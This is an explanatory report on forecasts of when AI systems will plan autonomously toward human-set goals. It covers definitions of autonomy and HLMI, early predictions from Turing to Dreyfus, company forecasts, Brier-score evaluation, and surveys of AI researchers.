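# When will machines plan on their own towards human goals? Estimates and their reliability

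## What is being forecast and how forecasts are scored

Autonomous planning is a machine's ability to take a goal from a person, work out the steps towards it, and carry them out without guidance. Computer scientists wrote the first programs that did this for puzzles and proofs in the 1950s. Ever since, people have been forecasting when machines would do the same for everyday tasks. The forecasts come from individual scientists and company heads, surveys of AI researchers, standing panels, public prediction websites, and calculations that extend measured trends. Their dates run from the next few years into the next century. Some of that spread reflects real disagreement about AI, but much of it comes from the questions, because hardly anyone has asked forecasters about autonomous planning itself. The capabilities they were asked about instead differ from it, and from one another, by more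 than their names suggest.

### Autonomous planning and degrees of delegation

The definition requires that a human supply the goal, that nobody specify the means, and that nobody steer the system while it works. The second condition rules out a payroll program that runs through the same fixed routine every month, however little attention it needs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists a similar capability called "autonomous goal-pursuit", in which systems formulate complex goals for themselves and pursue them without a human specifying the methods. Autonomous planning also leaves the methods to the system, but people choose the goal.

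An AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes a series of actions with software tools to complete a task, can work with more or less human guidance. Suppose someone uses one to organise a two-day conference for 150 people on a budget of 40,000 euros. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies such arrangements by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

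An event organiser acting as operator lists the jobs herself and asks the agent to do particular ones, such as drafting an invitation or totalling the hotel quotes. As collaborator, she splits the list with the agent. It compares venues while she rings the speakers, and either of them can change the plan. As consultant, she hands the planning to the agent, which still asks whether she would rather save on the catering or the hall. As approver, she hears from it only when it is stuck or needs her signature on the venue contract. As observer, she sets the date, size and budget, and after that she can only read a log of the agent's actions or switch it off. If the hall cancels, the agent finds another and changes the catering to stay under 40,000 euros.

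The observer's case is plainly autonomous planning. The approver's case arguably is too, most of the time, because the agent learns nothing about what to do next from a signature the organiser gives routinely, though it does learn something from a refusal. Feng and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that can earn money after one simple approval is about as risky as one that needs no approval.

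Feng and colleagues also treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent may stop to ask a human at every step because its developers built it that way. So forecasting when machines *can* plan on their own is different from forecasting when people will let them, and most published dates are for the former. To measure how much help an agent needs, Feng and colleagues propose running it on a set of tasks alone, then with approvals, then with advice, and so on, until its success rate passes a chosen threshold. The agent's level is the least human involvement it needs to pass. This depends heavily on the threshold chosen. An agent that organizes six out of ten conferences within budget, unaided, counts as autonomous at a 50% threshold but needs human help at a 90% threshold.

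### The General Problem Solver

By the bare definition, the capability is more than sixty years old. In *A General Problem-Solving Program for a Computer*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1959) described the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program that found its own route to a stated goal. They considered a solver to have a problem whenever it wants some state of affairs and does not immediately know how to attain it. A person gave GPS a problem by describing it in terms of objects and operators. In chess, the objects are positions and the operators are legal moves, while in logic they are formulas and the rules that turn one formula into another.

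The program's main method was means-ends analysis, which turns each obstacle into a smaller goal. Its inventors introduced it with the example of a parent trying to get a child to nursery school. The difference between what the parent has and what he wants is distance, which a car can change, but his car won't start. It needs a battery, a repair shop has batteries, and he needs a telephone to tell the shop he wants one.

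GPS worked the same way. It compared the current object with the goal object and picked out the most important difference. It then looked in a table for an operator that affects that kind of difference and tried to apply it. If the operator did not fit the object, GPS set a subgoal of changing the object until it did. Then it compared again. GPS checked each subgoal before pursuing it, and dropped it if the new difference was no easier to remove than the old one.

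Newell and colleagues published a complete run of GPS on a logic problem, which was to turn "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". GPS first detected that R was at the wrong end and applied the rule that swaps the two sides of an "and". The remaining bracket then had "implies" where the target had "or". The first rule GPS found for changing connectives led to a subgoal as hard as the current one, so it abandoned that attempt. The second rule rewrote "not-P implies Q" as "P or Q", and another swap corrected the order of P and Q. GPS went through sixteen goals and subgoals to make these three changes, and thirty-three for a simple trigonometric identity.

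GPS had a second method, which its makers called "planning". It removed detail from a problem, solved the simpler version, and used that solution as an outline for solving the full problem. In the printed example, the first outline could not be carried out, but the second worked.

So a human gave the goal, and the program found the steps without help. This didn't answer the forecasters' question, because the programmers had already done so much. They had listed every object and operator, and had written the table connecting operators to differences (though they thought a program could learn to infer that table). A conference organiser cannot list in advance everything that might go wrong with a caterer. Long plans were also a problem, because means-ends analysis looks only one step ahead, while the possibilities multiply with every step. If each of the twelve logic rules could apply every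 time, there would be 1,728 sequences of three steps and about 62 billion of ten. The inventors saw "some hope" that GPS might manage the common-sense thinking of daily life. Newell went on to concentrate on finding and overcoming the limitations and inflexibilities of these early programs, according to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *Allen Newell* (2024).

A date for autonomous planning means little unless the forecast specifies how broad the range of goals must be, how many steps the agent must complete, and how reliable the result must be. Reliability is harder to maintain over longer tasks because, as Feng and colleagues point out, simple errors can compound when no user intervenes. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never repairs a mistake completes a hundred-step job only 37% of the time. An agent that notices and corrects its errors can do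 far better, which is one reason why progress on long tasks is hard to predict from performance on short ones.

The same three dials explain why *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, can list fully autonomous agents as "not yet in operation" long after the General Problem Solver (GPS) proved its theorems. The compendium uses "fully autonomous" for agents that work over long time horizons and make every decision themselves, and its source for the remark dates from 2025.

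### What forecasters are asked instead

The substitute that surveys have used longest is high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) defined it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, kept that wording and told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. They also asked about full automation of labour, defined as the point when machines could be built to do any *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The researchers who answered placed full automation some seventy years later than HLMI, although the two events look nearly identical.

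Others have used the name HLMI for easier targets. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, with no condition on cost. Muehlhauser, in a 2016 study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, showed how many choices such a definition involves. His own version required a machine to match the median worker in 95% of occupations after at most six months of training, at up to 10,000 times the human's cost. For someone interested in jobs, he suggested 70% of occupations and twelve months of training at human cost. He complained that forecasters rarely specify their target this closely, so those whose forecasts were pooled may have been "trying to forecast radically different things".

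Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an even looser term, so each use needs an attributed definition. One careful definition comes from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's report on a survey of its standing panel. It requires a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, with running costs no more than five times the cost of the human.

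People who build computational models of AI progress prefer milestones inside AI companies. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), for instance, estimates when coding will be fully automated. A later milestone of this kind is the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), reached when an AI company would rather keep only its AI researchers than only the best human ones. Another forecasting target is the time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The non-profit METR tests for it, mostly with software tasks. The narrowest targets are single milestones. Grace and colleagues asked when an AI, given specifications, could build a website that takes payments, from scratch and "without more input from humans".

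| Substitute | Human states the goal | Machine chooses the steps | No guidance on the way | Extra demands and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | Implied | Implied | Yes: "unaided" | Every task, physical work included; better and cheaper than workers |
| Full automation of labour (Grace and colleagues) | Implied | Implied | Yes: "unaided" | Every occupation, physical work included; better and cheaper than workers |
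| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Implied | Partly: success counts task by task | Not stated | All non-physical occupations; 90th-percentile skill; cost cap; on the market |
| SAR | Implied | Yes, within research | Largely | Better than the best human researchers; one occupation |
| Time horizon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly software; fixed success rate; no need to be cheap |
| Payment website (Grace and colleagues) | Yes, with specifications | Yes | Yes, in so many words | One kind of job |

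A machine could organise conferences long before it could do every job in the economy, including roofing and surgery, more cheaply than people. Muehlhauser expected that by the time a machine reached human level in the last occupation on such a list, it would be vastly better than humans at most of the others. An HLMI date is therefore best read as a late limit for autonomous planning. A date for the payment website is best read as an early limit, because a system may pass that test and still be unable to organise a conference.

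AGI as the panel defines it is harder to classify, because a system might beat professionals at nearly every task on the panel's list while a person still strings the tasks together. Sarma and colleagues allow for this when they write that narrow economic capability may come before general autonomy. They also distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed, and when it affects society. The questions about single milestones did not require a capability to exist, since "feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build it in less than a year if it chose to. By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires the system to be on sale.

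### Reading a forecast

A headline such as "AGI by 2050" usually summarizes a spread of probability over many years. Grace and colleagues estimated this spread from three points per researcher. Half of the researchers named the years by which they would give the event a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance, and the other half gave their probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. Grace and colleagues then fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The median is the year in which the averaged curve crosses 50%. In the combined forecast, the event is as likely as not to have happened by then, but nobody need think that year itself especially probable. In the 2023 survey the curve for HLMI passed 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, so a headline could use either year.

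These forecasts rest on two assumptions. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that science continues without major negative disruption, so the HLMI forecast doesn't account for wars or collapses. The gamma curves fitted to the responses also always approach 100% eventually, so they can't represent any chance that HLMI never arrives.

The Forecasting Research Institute handled "never" separately by asking for the chance that AGI arrives before 2100, and then for the year if it does. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it arrives before 2100 and, if it does arrive by then, a 25% chance that it comes by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 0.8 gives an overall chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% around 2057, about seven years later than the 2050 median suggests if read alone. These figures are rough, because the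 calculation multiplies medians that may come from different people.

### Scoring a forecast

Before anyone can score a forecast, someone has to decide whether the event happened, which forecasters call resolution. A forecast that an agent will build a payment website is easy to resolve by giving an agent the specifications and checking whether it builds the site. A forecast of the time horizon resolves when METR publishes a figure. For AGI, the Forecasting Research Institute counts the event as having happened once more than half of its own panelists agree that AGI exists. HLMI has no such procedure, and it is hard to imagine one for the claim that machines *could* do every task if somebody built them.

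With enough resolved questions, one can check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen. Calibration alone is a weak test, because a forecaster who knows that half of the events in question occur can pass by saying 50% every time. The usual overall measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

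Suppose five AI milestones are due this year and four of them happen. A forecaster who gave each one 80% scores 0.04 on each of the four that happened and 0.64 on the fifth, for an average of 0.16. Giving each one 50% scores 0.25. Giving each one 99% scores about 0.20, which is worse than the forecaster at 80%, because the single miss adds 0.98 to the total before averaging. A forecaster who could tell the milestones apart, and gave 90% to the four and 20% to the fifth, would score 0.016.

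The score squares the error so that forecasters expect to do worse if they report a more dramatic or more cautious probability than they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest, and therefore best, when q equals p.

A forecast about 2050 cannot yet be scored this way. One can split it into yes-or-no forecasts for each year, but the scores for the early years are almost no help in judging whose curve is right for mid-century. Suppose one forecaster gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and another gives it 1%. If it has not arrived by then, they score 0.01 and 0.0001, both close to a perfect 0.

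We can check the same people's forecasts of nearer events. In April and May 2026, in the survey that produced the AGI dates, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked how long the time horizon at 80% success would be by the end of the year. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the expected rise had therefore happened with more than seven months of the year left.

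That is some reason to suspect that the panel's later dates are too late as well. The reason is stronger if the two forecasts rest on the same beliefs, but someone may underrate software agents and still be right that the last non-physical occupations will take decades to automate. Sarma and colleagues warn that good calibration on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy about unprecedented events, and find that the field has few resolved forecasts to calibrate on. The single milestones help most here, since their wording comes closest to autonomous planning and several of them, including the payment website, had even odds or better of becoming feasible by 2028.

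## Public predictions by individuals, 1950 to 2026

The oldest forecasts about thinking machines come from individual scientists, who gave dates in lectures or essays based on their own judgement. Most of those dates have passed, so we can check the forecasts, which we can't yet do with most survey answers about HLMI. None of the early forecasters made predictions specifically about autonomous planning, and only a few predicted anything close to it.

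### The founders of the field

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator puts written questions to a person and a machine and has to say which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. If he was counting in binary digits, that is 125 megabytes, which home computers had by 2000, but chatbots did not play this well until the mid-2020s, about a quarter of a century late. Turing also expected that by the end of the century one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted", which is impossible to judge because he did not say how much contradiction would refute it. The game also tests little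 planning, since a machine can hold a five-minute conversation without planning much beyond its next reply.

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell came closer to the subject in a lecture that Simon gave in November 1957. The extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) are mostly about "ill-structured" problems, in which the goal is vague or no known procedure leads to it. One of their examples was an executive drafting a sick-leave policy. They said that managers still handled such problems by judgement and intuition, but that researchers now had the elements of a theory for getting computers to solve them. A machine that could work out a sick-leave policy from a manager's stated aim would be planning on its own in a modest way. Simon and Newell gave no date for such a machine and wrote only of "a visible future" in which machines would handle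 every kind of problem that people do.

They did give a date, 1967, for four narrower events. A computer would be world chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". A computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs.

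The chess prediction came true thirty years late, if one counts the match in which IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. When the theorem prediction came true depends on which theorems count as important. On a strict reading, it took almost sixty years longer than Simon and Newell expected. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems and seemed to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of the most famous open questions in mathematics. The music prediction can't be judged, because Simon and Newell did not say which critics, or how many, had to be convinced. In the same lecture they mentioned a "competent judge" who already found a computer's compositions aesthetically interesting, so on a generous reading the prediction was nearly true when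 they made it. The psychology prediction failed, unless "qualitative statements" is read very broadly.

In 1998 a computer scientist asked Simon where he had published the chess prediction. In the emails that followed, Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon defended the four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again in the same position.

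Simon's most quoted forecast is that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date it to 1965. Muehlhauser (2016), who checked many early predictions in their original context for a second Open Philanthropy study, dates it to 1960, which moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980. He also doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs in rough physical surroundings, in face-to-face services and in "some kinds of nonprogrammed problem solving". This context softens the economic forecast, since an economy may leave a job to people even when machines could do it. The technical claim was still wrong, because Simon wrote that machines would be *capable* of any work, and in 1985 they were far from that.

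The mathematician I. J. Good changed his date in public several times. In 1959 he guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from 1972 to 1989. Good (1962) argued that the main difficulty was to build a machine with "the latent intelligence of a small lizard". A machine with a baby's intelligence would then cost many times more, and one with a baby Newton's a little more than that. He guessed 1978 for all three. In 1965 he wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine", one far beyond the cleverest human in every intellectual activity, was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, and by 1970 his date was about 1994, give or take ten years. All these dates passed without such a machine. The miss counts least against the 1965 prediction, because Good said only that the odds were better than even.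 A forecast of 51% would have a Brier score of 0.26, against 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

Marvin Minsky, another founder, said in 1961 that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". Because he said "may", no outcome could prove him wrong. In 1967 he predicted more firmly that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". That prediction failed, for any ordinary length of a generation.

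Minsky probably didn't make the most extravagant prediction attributed to him. In 1970 Brad Darrach quoted him in *Life* magazine as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it and later called the quotation made up. Muehlhauser sides with him, partly because the article has many other errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald Turing". Darrach also wrote that Shakey, a robot at Stanford, could explore the Moon for months, gathering rocks and deciding for itself when to bridge a crevice, "without a single beep of direction from the earth". His description of autonomous planning was as clear as any published at the time, but it was wrong about Shakey, which could barely get down a straight corridor.

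### Dreyfus and the other doubters

Other experts at the time were much more cautious. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist, expected in 1960 that people would go on setting the goals and judging the results while computers did the routine work in between. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much problem solving of military significance on their own until 1980. That would leave about fifteen years in which people and computers worked as partners, though he wrote that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought in 1963 that machines cleverer than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

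The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) made the full case against the optimists in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for RAND. He described a recurrent pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties". Chess was his best example. A program had beaten a weak player in 1956, and Newell, Shaw and Simon announced their own chess program two years later. A ten-year-old novice beat that program in 35 moves in 1960, and by Dreyfus's account nobody had improved it since. Dreyfus also rebutted an excited report that a computer had found a proof which "the greatest mathematicians of 2000 years" had missed. The theorem was that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, and Pappus had given the same proof around the year 300. Dreyfus also cited Newell's admission in 1962 that most of the problems of organising programs like the General Problem Solver remained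 unsolved.

Dreyfus argued that these difficulties all arose because the programs of the day searched through possibilities one after another. In his view, people instead keep a vague awareness of things at the edge of their attention, tell the essential from the incidental, and tolerate ambiguity until the context settles it. He concluded that progress on the harder kinds of intelligent activity had to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the only prototype was the human brain.

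Dreyfus's prediction was a far better forecast for the next decade or two than Simon's. Muehlhauser calls the critique largely correct, "for roughly the right reasons". Its claim about hardware was wrong, because today's language models handle ambiguity and context on digital computers. Muehlhauser defends Dreyfus by arguing that he used the term "digital computers" carelessly and meant those programmed by the methods of the 1960s. Many AI researchers at the time thought less of Dreyfus than Muehlhauser does. Seymour Papert of MIT wrote a long reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, to show that Dreyfus's errors were "not occasional".

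In 1965, people would have had good reason to trust the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop over Dreyfus, who turned out to be right about how difficult artificial intelligence would be. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) compares their predictions. The organisers, who gave artificial intelligence its name, included Minsky, Shannon and the designer of an early IBM computer. They had a record of solving problems that looked similar, and their proposal broke the problem into sensible parts. They expected ten men to make a "significant advance" on language, abstraction or self-improvement in one summer. Dreyfus had no background in computing.

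### Predictions in bulk

Famous cases are a poor sample, so researchers have also studied large collections of predictions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, commissioned a search of the online literature that found 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, 95 of which included a timeline.

Armstrong and colleagues sorted predictions by type and by method. A prediction might be a date, a scenario ("if this happens, so will that"), a plan, or a general claim about the field, such as that AI is impossible. The method might be a causal model, the extension of a trend, a comparison with similar cases, a philosophical argument, or only the judgement of an expert or an outsider. Most dates rest heavily on judgement, and psychologists have found that expert judgement is good when the same task recurs often and feedback is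 quick. People predicting human-level AI have neither repeated practice nor quick feedback, so the researchers expected the dates to be unreliable.

Excluding dates after 2100, the predictions had a standard deviation of 26 years and showed no sign of converging. More than a third gave a date for AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and those that had already failed followed the same pattern. Expert and non-expert predictions looked alike, which suggested that experts knew nothing useful about when AI would arrive.

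That last finding was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the analysis had identified experts using a column that recorded whether a prediction *relied on* expert authority. The public dataset had no column for whether the person making the prediction was an expert. The analysis therefore counted a journalist who relied on experts as an expert, and an AI researcher who gave an argument for a date as a non-expert. Five people, including Good and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, were counted as both. Sotala (2016), under the same title, accepted the correction and blamed a misunderstanding over how he had coded the data.

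Armstrong then counted the predictions again, grouped by the kind of person who made them, using a wider window of 10 to 25 years. AI Impacts, the research group Grace wrote for, separately found the middle date of the predictions made since 2000 by each kind of person. In both analyses, "AGI researchers" are people who work specifically on general intelligence.

| Group | Predicted AI 10 to 25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead | Middle date, predictions since 2000 |
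|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The tendency to put AI about twenty years away appears mainly among AGI researchers and futurists. The evidence for it among other AI researchers is thin. If their predictions of less than 75 years had been spread evenly, about 15% would have fallen in the window. In fact 27% did, but the group is small. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse" but still saw the tendency in every group except the last.

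AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes further corrections to the data. Its editors removed duplicates, survey results entered as single predictions, and statements that were not about general AI. They also added some predictions that the search had missed, and ended with 65. In this version, the time between a prediction and its predicted date hardly changed over the decades (the correlation was 0.13). The exception was six predictions from before 1980, which were all below the median of thirty years. Six independent predictions would all fall below the median by chance only 1.6% of the time.

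Muehlhauser is wary of finding any strong pattern in this collection, because 46 of the 65 predictions come from three sources. Five come from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. He also thinks the hype about human-level machines peaked between 1956 and 1973, and rejects the common story that AI researchers have promised them continuously since the 1950s. The boom of the early 1980s was about expert systems, programs that applied specialist rules to one narrow job, and the MIRI search found only three individual predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992.

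Muehlhauser takes a weaker version of the "always twenty years away" complaint seriously. People who have no idea when a technology will arrive may feel that ten years is too soon to be credible and that more than fifty sounds overconfident, so they choose something in between. They would give the same number of years however close the technology was, so their forecasts are not evidence of when it will arrive. In the published forecasts up to 2016, the median date had moved about a year later for every year that passed.

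### Forecasts from the AI companies

The best-known recent predictions come from people who run AI companies, and their timescale is months, compared with decades for Simon's. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that scores public predictions, marks both as missed.

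Altman's sentence is hard to grade. It includes the word "might", which the website's short version ("AI agents join the workforce in 2025") omits. The part about changing what companies produce is more substantial, but he did not say how many companies would be affected or how much their output would change. It is also a forecast about adoption, which could lag well behind capability.

Amodei's forecast has a number and a deadline, but it is unclear whose code he meant. Ninety per cent is much easier to reach at Anthropic than worldwide, and the worldwide figure had not been reached by September 2025. The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of autonomous planning, because a programmer can have an AI write every line while choosing each step herself, as the conference organiser does when she acts as operator.

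Sam Altman announced in October 2025 that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and he said that it might fail. In September 2026 OpenAI declared the first goal met. An intern works out how to do tasks assigned by someone senior, so the goal amounts to autonomous planning on tasks of limited length. But the term "intern" is vague about how long the tasks are and how often the intern has to succeed. By OpenAI's estimate, its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that people gave them in October. Someone who expects an intern to finish most tasks of that length could reasonably say that OpenAI missed the goal.

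The goal for 2028 is even closer to this report's question, because a true researcher would need to plan over weeks or months. It probably requires less ability than a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which must be better than the best people in the field.

AI Forecast Ledger had settled five forecasts by September 2026 and counts one as a success, the prediction that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Todd, looking at the same period, judges the companies much more favourably. He concludes that their leaders were "only a little" too optimistic, and that someone who read a claim about the next six months as meaning the next six to 18 months would have predicted well.

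The two verdicts are compatible because the website records whether an event met its deadline, while Todd estimates how late it was. The upper end of his range of six to 18 months is also a larger error than it sounds, since it is three times the promised wait. Simon and Newell's chess champion took four times as long as they predicted. If OpenAI's March 2028 goal for an automated researcher slipped in the same proportion as Todd's upper end, the researcher would arrive around the beginning of 2033. There is no particular reason to expect errors to grow in proportion to the length of a forecast, but a record of short forecasts can't rule it out.

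### Cotra's and Todd's scores for themselves

Forecasts for the coming year can be checked much sooner than predicted dates for human-level AI. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, published a set of forecasts for 2026 on January 14 of that year. The best model measured by then had a time horizon of about five hours at 50% success. If the trend since 2019 continued, the horizon would reach a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Progress may have sped up, so she forecast 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

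In February METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. On March 5, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) withdrew her forecast as much too conservative and guessed that time horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

Nothing had refuted her prediction yet, since 12 hours is less than 24. But even at the old pace, ten more months would raise the figure from 12 hours to between 30 and 40, near the top of her original range. The measurement was uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model. METR estimated that 19 of its tasks would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of those at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra suspected that METR would have trouble writing harder tasks fast enough to check her new guess.

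She also gave a reason why the number of hours might soon matter less. Most year-long projects are made up of many shorter tasks, so if agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some of them might act as managers and divide a project of any size among the rest. She thought this probably wouldn't fully work, because splitting up a six-month project so cleanly that no worker needs to understand the whole project might itself take two months. An agent that plans autonomously would have to do this splitting, and it could be good at each piece of a project long before it was good at dividing one up.

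In a March 2025 article, Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. In a broader review published in October 2026, he says he now thinks his predictions were too slow. Of the informal figures the 2025 article gave for the end of 2026, he counts about three as on track and three or four as too low.

In August 2025 he joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. For FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, he forecast a top score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. For LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. His forecast of a six-hour time horizon at 80% success by the end of the year was better, and looked on track. His forecast for AI companies'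 revenue may prove too high. He counts three formal forecasts inside the ranges he had given and two misses, both of which predicted much slower progress than occurred.

His worst miss was on mathematics. He gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous open problem by December 2027. By his account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. If formal validation confirms the solution, his Brier score on that question will be 0.86. He had thought there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making new discoveries.

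Todd attributes his other errors to two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he did not know whether that would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low benchmark scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, and the same proportional rise from 10% would take the score to 20%, but he had been thinking of 12%.

Both mistakes would push many forecasts in the same direction, so his five formal forecasts count as fewer than five independent tests. He also underestimated how quickly AI systems would improve but correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by this point, a difference that matters for autonomous planning.

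### Vague wording, selection and motive

All these scores depend on someone deciding afterwards what a prediction meant. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to score old forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead. He could learn little from them, because many were too imprecise to judge and few came with a stated degree of confidence. Recent predictions can be hard to score for similar reasons. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as missed because the number of radiologists in the United States grew. That growth is a good reason to reject his advice, but it doesn't show whether his forecast was right, because the forecast was about how well machines would read scans.

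Selection also distorts the record. AI Forecast Ledger logs what it calls the "loudest" predictions, which favors bold early dates over cautious late ones. AI Impacts found a similar bias in older data, where people who volunteered a date in public gave one roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys. A collection of famous predictions will therefore make the field look more overoptimistic than it was. Self-assessments may have the opposite bias. Cotra and Todd both reported that their forecasts had been too slow, at a time when admitting this made them look more prescient than their critics. Someone whose forecasts had been too fast had less reason to write about it.

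Company leaders have a motive to name early dates, because investors and recruits like to hear that a product is about to change the world. That is a fair reason to discount a forecast when there is no other evidence to judge it by, but it doesn't show that the forecast is false. The founders of the field made much larger errors without a product to sell. Leaders also see models before outsiders do and decide how much to spend on the next one, so a goal like OpenAI's is partly a plan that the company can fund.

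People with a stake in a forecast are sometimes right about it. Todd recalls that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the recent progress in mathematics, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews admits that he thought people who gave up other careers to work on AI were making "a pretty bad bet", and that it worked out beyond anything he had imagined. His examples are people who became prominent because the bet worked out, so they don't show how often such bets succeed.

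## Surveys of AI researchers

A survey can include researchers who would never choose to publish a prediction, and everyone answers the same questions. The longest series comes from AI Impacts, where Katja Grace led surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The main questions are about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour, both of which require far more than autonomous planning. But the surveys also list narrower milestones, a few of which describe an AI doing a whole job by itself. AI has since reached several of these, so we can compare the researchers' dates with what happened.

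### Who answered

For the 2022 survey, Grace's team wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. About 17% (738 people) took part. In 2023 the team added four more conferences and journals and invited everyone whose address they could find. They sent 20,066 emails, of which 18,459 arrived, and 2,778 people responded (15% of those reached). Researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held similar opinions to the full sample, so the wider pool probably doesn't explain the changes since 2022.

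More than 1,000 researchers took part in the fourth survey in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026. Until then, people kept quoting answers from October 2023. In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues still described the October 2023 survey as the most recent large one.

Because 85% of the people invited didn't answer, enthusiasts could have skewed the result by answering more often than others. The team tried to prevent this by describing the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". They also offered $50 to one pilot group and nothing to another. Far more of the group offered money answered, so the team then paid everyone. Among the 2023 respondents, 95% finished the survey, and only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive.

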